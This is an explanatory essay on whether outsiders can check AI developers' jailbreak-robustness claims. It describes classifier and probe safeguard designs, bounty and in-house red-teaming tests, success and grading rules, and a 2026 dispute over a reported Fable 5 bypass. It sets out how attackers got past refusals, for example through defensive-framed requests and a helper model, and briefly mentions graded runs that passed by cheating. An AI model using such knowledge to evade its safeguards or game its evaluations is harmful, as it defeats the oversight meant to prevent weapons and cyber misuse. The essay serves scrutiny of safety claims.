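# Can outsiders check jailbreak-robustness claims that rest on a developer's own undisclosed attacks?

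## What is a jailbreak-robustness claim, and which parts of the test stay private?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google try to stop their AI models from helping with certain tasks, especially making biological or chemical weapons and attacking computer systems. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A single universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of prohibited answers, and this kind worries developers most because someone planning serious harm needs many answers. A jailbreak-robustness claim is a developer's statement that its safeguards hold up against jailbreaks. The evidence usually comes from red teaming, which means making authorized attacks on a system to find its weaknesses.

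Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes in its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses. So a robustness claim is a claim of degree, that a given amount of effort by given people failed to get a given amount of prohibited output from the model. The public mostly has to take the developer's word for the degree. Much safety testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). The best-known models also have closed safeguards, which outsiders can probe only by using the product, because the code, the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the thresholds are private.

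### One request through a closed safeguard

Suppose a user asks Claude about the chemistry of a toxin. A classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system, may read the request first and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the basic design, in which one classifier checks the request and another checks the answer. Both are trained on artificial examples that Anthropic generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the checks also cover files, web search results and the model's stored memory of the user, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block.

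If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests. This training is weak protection on its own. In one automated test that Anthropic ran in 2025, Claude without classifiers stopped only 14% of the jailbreak prompts.

A monitor may also check the model's internal activity while the model composes its answer. This monitor is usually a probe, a very small classifier that takes as input the numbers the network computes as it processes text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a probe checks every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier checks the exchange too, and the system makes its final decision from a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier). In a month's trial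 on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has also put probes into its own products.

The last layer is the output classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. In its newer systems, Anthropic has merged this layer with the first, so one classifier checks the question and answer together. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage checks only whether a conversation concerns biology and leaves the harder judgment to a second stage.

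The user sees very little of this. In the chat product, a notice appears when a blocked request goes to a less capable model, and a label names the model that answered. Programmers who use Claude through its API, the interface for sending requests from software, see somewhat more. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they receive a stop reason of "refusal", usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation, though the category and explanation can be empty. The block can come before the answer starts or partway through it. Anthropic explains in a billing guide that a refusal by the model itself can carry the same stop reason, and that the category identifies a classifier block.

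The documented fields include no score or threshold, and they don't show how close a permitted request came to being blocked. A request that the probe escalated and the second classifier then cleared looks the same as any other permitted request. Anthropic also factors in "a range of account trust signals" without listing them, so two people who send identical words may face slightly different safeguards.

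### The seven parts of a claim

To understand a robustness claim, a reader needs to know which version was tested, what access the testers had, which attacks they used, what their attack budget was, what counted as success, who graded the attempts, and what the result was.

The version tested means the model together with the safeguards around it, and a product name isn't enough to identify both. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced one underlying model under two names, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. One name can also cover different safeguards over time. After an outside report of a bypass earlier in 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 but kept the name, so tests of "Fable 5" from before and after that change concern different safeguards.

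Access covers what the testers could use and what help they had. In Anthropic's public contest in February 2025, an automated grader told attackers whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic pointed out that a real criminal would get no such feedback, which made the contest easier than a real attack in that respect.

The attacks are the techniques the testers tried, whether written by people or generated by software. The choice of attacks can affect the result more than anything else in the test. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads red teaming work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, described breaking one model in about ten minutes with a public attack his team already knew. A model released six months later took the team over seven hours. A tester who didn't know the public attack might have reported the first model as much tougher than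 it was.

The attack budget is the time, attempts, money, computing power and skill allowed to the attackers. Developers tend to quote the hours, but hours worked by an expert with automated tools aren't comparable to those worked by a curious amateur.

The success criterion is the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded, including which questions the model has to answer and how fully. Robustness on one set of questions does not imply robustness on another. Davies reports that, on a single model, his team needed about five hours to get answers to a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

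Someone then has to apply the rule, and in the 2025 contest Anthropic did. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic ruled that one had a universal jailbreak, another was borderline, and the other two did not meet the contest's guidelines.

The remaining part is the result, which may be an attack success rate or a null result. An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack met the test's success criterion. A null result means that no attack met that criterion.

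### A worked example

The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, makes a typical claim: in over 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack on the system drew answers to all eight target queries "comparable in detail to an undefended model". The claim includes the result, one measure of the budget and a loose form of the criterion. It omits the access, the attacks and the grader, and identifies the version only as "this system". The body of the paper gives many more details, but not all of them.

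| Part | In the sentence | Added in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues | Still private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | "This system" | Classifiers and probe guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The weights and the escalation threshold |
| Testers' access | Nothing | API access, plus the target queries and sample grading rubrics | Little of importance |
| Attacks | Nothing | Two broad classes that beat an older system | The attacks tried on this system |
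| Attack budget | Over 1,700 hours | About 198,000 attempts; bounties of up to $35,000 | The number and skill of the attackers |
| Success criterion | All eight queries, "comparable in detail" | At least half the rubric score of an unguarded model | The eight queries and their rubrics |
| Who graded | Nothing | Language models, using rubrics that language models wrote | The graded answers |
| Result | No attack met the criterion | One attack answered more than five of the eight queries | That attack |

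Some of these additions change how the sentence reads. "Comparable in detail" means half as detailed, which makes the test of the safeguard stricter than the wording suggests, since a half-complete answer counts against it. Requiring answers to all eight queries makes the test more lenient. Cunningham and colleagues found one "high-risk vulnerability", their term for an attack that answers more than five of the eight queries at the half-detail mark, and an attacker needed 30 hours to find it. A footnote in the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a *majority* of target queries. The attack they found would seem to meet that definition, so the absence of a universal jailbreak depends on requiring all eight.

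The hours are softer than they look, too. The authors estimated them from API logs, counting activity in five-minute blocks.

Claims also lose parts when they are summarized. In its summary of the same work for a general audience, Anthropic writes that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak" but omits the half-detail rule. Anthropic's claim about Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, had even less detail. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust. As reported, the robustness claim includes a version and a result but not the other five parts. It may well be true, since a better classifier can block less and catch as much, but the statement doesn't include enough information to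 check it.

### Who runs the test

The developer's own staff design, run and score an in-house test. In a commissioned test, the developer invites or pays outsiders to work under its terms. In an independent test, outsiders choose their own attacks and may publish the result without the developer's approval.

SC Media reported that Anthropic's in-house automated attacks on Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic called the tasks mostly simple. In an independent test, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI put four companies' models under identical conditions to find out what it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for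 under $300.

Many published claims mix these kinds of test. Anthropic presents internal and external red teaming of the cyber safeguards together in its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. The January 2026 claim also mixes them. Outsiders attacked through a bounty program supported by the security company HackerOne, which makes it a commissioned test, but Anthropic wrote the questions and built the grader. The paper's credits also list two of its authors, both at Anthropic, as having "conducted classifier red-teaming". Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the 1,700 hours include their work.

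It is hard to say whether AISI counts as an independent tester. Its staff look for new attacks themselves, but Davies describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to report and fix what they find. The independence of a given AISI test depends on whether AISI could have published the result over the company's objection, which an acknowledgment in a paper does not show.

### Repeating a test and refuting its conclusion

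Checking a claim can mean either of two things. One is repeating the developer's test on the same version, with the same attacks, queries and grading rule, to see whether the result is the same. That would check the developer's report of what happened. An outsider can't do this for the January 2026 claim, because the attacks, queries, rubrics and graded answers are all private, as the table shows.

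The other is to refute the conclusion with a new attack. An outsider needs only the product and an attack that works, not the developer's records. A successful attack would undercut the "strong protection" that the authors infer from the test, though the original sentence would still be true, because nobody in Anthropic's test succeeded.

The same paper gives an example of this. An earlier version of the system received 569,000 queries under the same bounty program, and no one found a jailbreak that answered every question. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was still accurate, but it did not show that the system had no universal jailbreak.

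In computer security, Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims therefore have to improve through counterexamples, much as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's account.

In practice, an outsider can't easily refute the claim. Without the eight queries, the outsider must choose others, and the developer can reply that these were the wrong ones or that the answers revealed nothing dangerous. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a similar dispute within days of the model's launch in June 2026, when an outside hacker announced a jailbreak and Anthropic answered that it wasn't a real one. Testing also costs money. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including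 some about biology, with the stated aim of disrupting large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and a well-meaning tester presumably pays too. A developer can also retrain the classifier after learning of a successful attack, and the refutation then applies to a version that is no longer on sale.

Still, an outsider with ordinary access might refute a claim but can't confirm one. If someone attacks Fable 5 for a month without success, the safeguard may be strong, or there may be a better attack they didn't think of, and the refusal notices look the same in both cases.

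## What do developers publish about their own tests?

Developers describe their jailbreak tests in system cards and research papers. A system card comes out with each major model and covers topics from coding ability to weapons risk, so jailbreak tests get only a few pages. A paper about a single safeguard has room for the numbers behind a claim. Anthropic has published both, and in both, the system people attacked sometimes differed from the one customers got.

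### The 2025 study

In February 2025, Anthropic published its first study of Constitutional Classifiers, the input and output classifiers that guard Claude. It had invited outside jailbreakers to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by a prototype. The participants received ten forbidden questions and could win up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found such a jailbreak.

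The prototype wasn't practical to sell because it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic therefore built an updated version, but tested it with software. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks, and sent them to a newer release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the computing cost.

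Anthropic wrote that the updated version had "a similar level of robustness". The 3,000 hours of testing don't support that claim, because they were spent on the prototype. The prototype may have been robust partly because it refused so much harmless material, a fault that Anthropic later fixed. A classifier with that fault will also refuse many attacks disguised as harmless material. The automated test doesn't establish similar robustness either, because it uses a fixed list of prompts, while a person who gets blocked tries something else.

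The two tests also measured different things. In the human test, people tried to find one attack that worked on ten questions. The automated test counted how many individual prompts got through, about 440 of 10,000. That count doesn't show whether a patient attacker could have turned one of those 440 into a universal jailbreak.

The best argument for applying the human result to both versions is that they did about equally well against the automated prompts. This would be good evidence if scores on such prompts reliably predicted how a system does against people, but Anthropic's post doesn't show that they do, or give the prototype's score on the prompts.

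Later tests count against the argument. One participant found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public demonstration that same month. Cunningham and colleagues then rebuilt the 2025 design with a refusal rate low enough for everyday use and opened it to bounty hunters, who found four attacks that got the model to answer all eight of that test's questions. The attackers estimated that each took 27 hours on average. The model and the number of questions differed from the original test, but the result shows that people could break a usable version of the design.

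### The 2026 successor

In the 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues, people attacked the production system itself, which avoided the main weakness of the first study. They tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In over 1,700 hours, they found one high-risk vulnerability (an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions) and no attack that got answers to all eight.

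The attackers came through Anthropic's bounty program and didn't have to pay for their queries. Anthropic gave them practice questions with the grading rubrics, after finding that this improved submissions. It also paid bonuses for answers at least 75% as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

The authors' main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, and they used it to compare four designs:

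| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Attacks in the bounty that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design: separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
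| Production system, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The rate falls with every new design, and Cunningham and colleagues call the last result the strongest of the four, but that result is based on a single vulnerability. If vulnerabilities turn up at random at a fixed rate per query, a test that finds *m* of them on average has an e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) chance of finding one or none. For a production system as weak as the third design, *m* would be about 1.7 over 198,000 queries, and the chance would be about 48%. For one as weak as the 2025 design, *m* would be about 3.7 and the chance about 12%. So the bounty gives moderate evidence that the production system is more robust than the 2025 design, but hardly any that it is more robust than the third.

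Queries also aren't really independent draws. The production test averaged about one query every half minute, which suggests that a query was often a small variation in a longer attack. A thousand near-copies of a failed prompt lower the rate as much as a thousand new ideas. The authors also changed the test for the last two designs, replacing four of the eight questions, introducing the practice material and shifting the prize money toward universal jailbreaks. The designs guarded different Claude models too, though the authors argue that the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them.

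The production system looks less robust when judged by discovery times. Its one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, while those in the third design took 33 hours on average, and the universal jailbreak for the second design took 100. Cunningham and colleagues emphasize the minimum time instead, which puts the production system first. But the minimum tends to rise when attackers find fewer vulnerabilities, and they found only one in the production system. The researchers prefer the rate because the other measures depend more heavily on how many queries each system received.

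The paper also reports a test in which the researchers replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red teaming and measured how many would get past different classifiers. The best probe let through about 1.4%. When the researchers combined two classifiers, they chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the same exchanges they used for the score, which makes the combination look somewhat better than it would on fresh attacks. However, equal weights worked nearly as well for the main combination. Replaying recorded attacks is an easy way to compare classifiers, but it has the same limitation as the 10,000 automated prompts of 2025, because a recorded attacker can't respond to a block.

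Even a good classifier can fail because of the software around it. During development and red teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end. They thank AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but they don't report what each group found.

### The system card for Claude Fable 5

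Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) has about four pages on the robustness of the cybersecurity safeguards. As a rough standard, Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though not to be perfect. An outsider could in principle show that this is false, which makes it more useful than a general assurance. It would be more useful still if Anthropic had defined who counts as a top expert and how much an attack must achieve to defeat the safeguards.

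Most of the tests used a set of realistic hacking tasks. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete. This is a sensible precaution, because a tester could otherwise credit the safeguard when the model simply lacked the skill to do the task. Anthropic describes the kinds of task but doesn't list the tasks or say how many there were.

The largest test was a public bounty run with the security company Gray Swan. By June 5 it had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that each worked on a single task, in both cases one of the simpler ones. They were attacking the older Claude Opus 4.8, protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and by a probe that Anthropic had trained separately for Opus 4.8. A smaller private bounty targeted Fable 5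 and drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

There were about 50 attempts against the stand-in for every submission against Fable 5. This is a much smaller substitution than the one in 2025, because both models had the same classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems were "not identical". It also notes that participants couldn't run highly automated attacks, because they had no API access, and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. A real attacker who pays for the API could do both.

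Anthropic's in-house test allowed more automation. An attacking program, built on a version of Opus 4.7 that doesn't refuse harmful requests, tried to get the target model to complete the shorter tasks. It had up to 400 turns per run and could backtrack when blocked. This test produced the success rates that SC Media reported, about 5% for Fable 5 and 57% for Opus 4.8. Against Opus 4.7, the program succeeded on 73% of the tasks. The high scores on the older models are useful because they show that the program could break a weaker safeguard, a comparison the bounty lacks.

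Anthropic doesn't consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses. That may be right, but a reader can't tell which tasks make up the 5%, or whether they number 1 out of 20 or 50 out of 1,000.

The table rates what the card discloses about these three tests and two of the outside tests, by AISI and the security firm 10a Labs. "Stated" means a reader can tell what the testers did or found, and "partly stated" means something important is missing.

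| Test | Version | Access | Attacks | Budget | Success criterion | Who graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Not stated | Stated |
| Private bounty | Partly stated | Stated | Not stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Not stated | Stated |
| In-house program | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Not stated | Stated |
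| AISI | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Stated |
| 10a Labs | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Not stated | Stated |

Anthropic always reports the result but almost never says who graded it. Graders in the bounties had real discretion, because participants could use other AI models as helpers as long as the target model did "all of the key intellectual work". The budget entries are incomplete mostly because they omit how many people attacked and how skilled they were. Both details are missing for the public bounty, where Anthropic gives the number of attempts, and for 10a Labs, where it gives the hours (about 20, on a single task).

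The version column matters because safeguards change quickly. Anthropic says in the card that its classifier settings vary between products and that it updates them on a different schedule from its models. It describes its Fable 5 results on harmful requests as a snapshot from early June.

Anthropic tested how its models handle requests that violate its usage policy by sending harmful requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas. Fable 5 gave a harmless response to 96.94% of them, with a margin of error of 0.21 points. Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's extra safeguards, scored 97.09%. These results are easy to confuse with jailbreak robustness, but the test didn't include a determined attacker who keeps looking for a way through. The jailbreak section of the card gives no margins of error, so the card's most precise safety percentages have little bearing on whether someone can break the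 safeguards.

### Claims about newer models

Anthropic worded its main claim differently for the next model, Claude Fable 5.1. In June it had reported that the bounty produced no universal jailbreak. In the summary of the September *System Card* (2026), it writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". That claim could be true even if Anthropic had found a serious jailbreak, as long as the jailbreak was rated below "critical". Anthropic published the severity scale separately, and readers who don't know it can't tell whether the September claim is stronger or weaker than the June one.

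The list of forbidden tasks changed too. Anthropic lets every Fable 5.1 user search source code for vulnerabilities, which it had counted among the cyber uses to block on Fable 5. Anyone comparing jailbreak rates for the two models would have to leave such tasks out, because a request that would have taken a successful attack on Fable 5 is allowed on Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, describes the model's cyber safeguards as "comparably robust" to those on Fable 5.1. In November, Anthropic described Fable 5.2 as being as robust as Fable 5.1. Both claims depend on the tests of Fable 5.1, so any weakness those tests missed would undermine them as well as the original claim about Fable 5.1. To check either comparison, a reader would also need to know whether both models faced the same attackers, or at least the same attacks.

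Anthropic gives figures for the benefit to customers, but its accompanying statement about robustness has none. According to Help Net Security, the drop of about 55% in Fable 5.2's blocks breaks down into about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, measured in early testing across three Anthropic products. AISI and two other organizations tested the underlying model before release, but a test of the model alone can't show how well the classifiers around it resist attacks.

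### An outside review of the documents

The table above covers one company, so it can't show whether OpenAI, Google, xAI or Meta disclose more. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents for transparency and verifiability but didn't test the models. Outsiders couldn't have tested them at that point, because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide in response to an emergency US export control order.

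CAISS found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on model settings that the public API doesn't offer. These findings concern tests of ability, but two of the obstacles also apply to the in-house jailbreak test. Its tasks are private, and the attacking program runs on a version of Opus 4.7 that lacks the usual refusals and isn't available through the public API.

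The researchers found similar limits in the OpenAI and Google cards. They credit Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (test material leaking into a model's training data), but fault it for no longer disclosing some details about contamination. On this evidence, at least three companies regularly publish test results that are hard to verify. CAISS's comparison doesn't cover xAI or Meta.

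CAISS's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic reported several declines in safety but placed them beneath a reassuring headline. One of its examples is weaker protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a file or web page hijack the model. But Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark, so the decline can't hold across every test.

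A similar complaint applies to the jailbreak results. Anthropic concludes in the card's summary that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", while AISI reports in the body that it had a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. The summary is still defensible, because AISI hadn't reliably completed long hacking tasks when the card came out and warned against reading its times as a measure of relative robustness. But someone who read only the summary would probably not guess that the first success came so quickly.

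CAISS also objected to a safeguard that it said lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without telling users. This criticism may be out of date if CAISS meant the safeguard against using Claude to develop competing AI models. According to Anthropic's changelog, the company revised its description of that safeguard on June 11, two days after publishing the card. Under the new description, a request that triggers the safeguard goes to an Opus model, and users of Anthropic's apps see a notice.

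## What counts as a successful jailbreak, and who decides?

Developers usually write their own criteria for a successful jailbreak, and the same attack can count as a serious safeguard failure under one criterion and as no failure under another.

### One attack under three rules

Suppose an attacker finds a prompting technique that gets full answers from a model to seven of eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons, but the model refuses the eighth.

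| Rule for success | What it takes | This attack | What the developer could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to all the questions | 8 of 8 | Fails | No universal jailbreak |
| Answers to more than 75% of the questions in one domain | 7 of 8 | Succeeds | One universal jailbreak |
| Any prohibited answer | 1 of 8 | Succeeds | One jailbreak |

Each report would be accurate. The best rule depends on what a real attacker needs. Requiring all eight answers makes sense if a weapon takes all eight steps and the attacker can't learn a missing one elsewhere. But if the attacker gets seven answers and can find the eighth in a textbook, this rule misses a dangerous failure. Counting any prohibited answer has the opposite fault, because one leaked fact counts as much as a complete set of instructions.

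A rule that requires an attack to work on every question also becomes harder to meet as the list grows. If an attack works on 90% of questions, and its results on different questions are independent, it has a 43% chance of passing an eight-question test and a 35% chance of passing a ten-question test. Anthropic's first study used ten questions and its later bounties used eight, so "no universal jailbreak" meant slightly different things in the study and the bounties.

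The number of successes in Anthropic's public contest of February 2025 depends on the rule used to count them. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight, and Anthropic accepted one of those four as having a clear universal jailbreak. An attacker could plausibly stop at seven answers, since all four finalists needed at least three more hours of work to answer the last question after answering the other seven.

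Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because it expects someone without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. But the same report and the later paper by Cunningham and colleagues describe universal jailbreaks as needing to work on only a majority of questions. The attack in the table would therefore meet that description but fail the contest's rule. Anthropic also acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a small amount of guidance.

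Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to identify a quantitative or precise target" for robustness because nobody can ground the risk of an AI-assisted weapon in real-world statistics. It settled on a mostly qualitative goal of putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. The report does contain one number that outsiders could use, a forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The forecast isn't a pass mark, but someone with a record of when each jailbreak became public and when Anthropic fixed it could check whether it came true.

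### How complete does an answer have to be?

The example assumed "full" answers, but someone has to decide what counts as full. Anthropic's graders use a rubric that lists details an unguarded version of the model often includes when answering the same question. An answer counts as full if it contains enough of these details.

In the 2025 contest, some questions required a much more complete answer than others, relative to what the unguarded model would normally give. Anthropic published the pass marks along with the unguarded model's average scores. On one question, an attacker needed 4 points where the unguarded model averaged 9.6, or about 42% of its score. On another, the attacker also needed 4 points, but the unguarded model averaged only 4.4, so the pass mark was about 91% of its score.

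Anthropic concluded from these scores that jailbreaks usually make a model's answers worse, which matters because worse answers are less useful to a criminal. It wrote that the unguarded model's average was "consistently much higher" than that of the successful jailbreaks. That is true of most questions, but on the one with the 91% pass mark, the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points, which was higher than the unguarded model's average. This is probably because the jailbreak average includes only answers that passed, while the unguarded average includes bad answers too. Anthropic points out that the scores are also biased in the other direction, because attackers moved on as soon as they passed, so their scores don't show how good the answers could have become. The contest scores alone are weak evidence either way, but Anthropic also cites a separate internal study of one jailbreak that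 found degraded answers.

Another drawback of using the unguarded model as the baseline is that the baseline rises with every new model. Half of the information a 2026 model can provide about a toxin may be more than everything a 2024 model could provide. So a developer that keeps the pass mark at 50% for both models is not holding the amount of dangerous information constant.

Graders also make mistakes. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, of which 10 succeed. A grader that recognizes nine of the 10 but also counts 2% of the failures as successes will report about 29. A stricter grader that raises no false alarms but misses half of the successes will report five. When a developer claims that nobody succeeded, missed successes matter more than false alarms, because a single one would disprove the claim. Having a person review the reported successes removes false alarms, but it can't find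 the successes that the grader missed.

Grading is easier for hacking tasks because software can check whether an attack reached its goal. Anthropic's in-house test of its cyber safeguards uses this kind of check, but adds a language model as a second grader to catch runs that passed by cheating.

The counting rule can matter as much as the grader. An attack that works on 2% of tries has a success rate of 2% if every try counts separately, but 87% if a request counts as broken when any of 100 independent tries works. Chouldechova and colleagues argued in 2025 that comparisons of attack success rates are often invalid because the rates don't measure the same thing.

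A 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much the number of successful jailbreaks can depend on who makes the final ruling. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking the model's cyber safeguards and reported 11 "candidate breaks" across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allows the individual requests in all 11. Seven of the sessions produced no working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). The other four did, but only with help from a second, less capable model. The test therefore produced 11 successes by the testers' provisional count, four if success requires a working exploit, and none if Fable 5.1 must also produce it alone.

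Anthropic's count of zero is defensible because its claim is about what Fable 5.1 will do. But a real attacker can use two models as easily as one, so it matters whether the weaker model could have succeeded by itself. Anthropic says it expects the model could have, but doesn't report testing this.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about what counts as a serious jailbreak took one of the world's most capable AI models off the market for over two weeks.

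When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it said that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether testers had found partial jailbreaks. They had found some. The system card described two attacks that each worked on a single task, and the UK AI Security Institute had also made progress. At this stage, the public was fairly well placed to look for a counterexample, because anyone with an account could attack the product, but nobody outside Anthropic knew how many tasks an attack had to unlock to count as universal.

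On the evening of June 11, Amazon called officials in the Trump administration about a report in which its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its call surprised many people. Amazon didn't publish the report, and its spokesperson declined to discuss any conversations with officials.

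A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Late that afternoon, the Commerce Department put both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

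The public now had neither the report nor the model, and it was unclear which model had been attacked. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, while other accounts said it was Fable. The difference matters because Anthropic's robustness claim was about Fable's safeguards, most of which Mythos lacks.

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said that the government's letter contained no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the directive. In its view, the attack had uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass.

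The statement also defined a universal jailbreak as one that can "very broadly bypass the model's safeguards" and unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. Unlike the eight-question rule for weapons, this definition includes no number. Readers could see that finding a few known bugs falls well short of it, but they couldn't tell how much more the attack would have needed to achieve or whether Anthropic had described the attack fairly.

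The first outside account came from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, who helped create some of the first programs that pay hackers for reporting bugs. Anthropic gave her the report privately, and she wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers had tested the models on open-source code with known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers then got results from ordinary defensive requests and several manual steps. Moussouris argued that this wasn't a bypass, because defenders need a model to find and repair flaws.

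Moussouris is well qualified to judge this, and her account was by far the most detailed available, but Anthropic picked her. She told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls, but Luta Security acknowledges that Moussouris's colleagues hadn't read the report. Their letter is evidence of what experts thought about the policy, but it adds little information about the attack.

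Her account also gives the other side some support, because Fable 5 refused at first and the researchers eventually got past the safeguard. That is a successful jailbreak if any blocked behavior counts, but probably not if only behavior that helps attackers counts.

The government stated its position in interviews and on social media, without a technical explanation. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes an X post by David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had broken the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest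 AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic told the outlet that the company never refused to fix anything.

Sacks and Anthropic were partly applying different criteria. Anthropic judged the attack by the model's output, which was a handful of minor bugs. Sacks focused on the capabilities behind the safeguard, and argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Both criteria have merit, because a small flaw in a safeguard matters more when the model is more capable, but only if an attacker can use that flaw to reach the dangerous capabilities.

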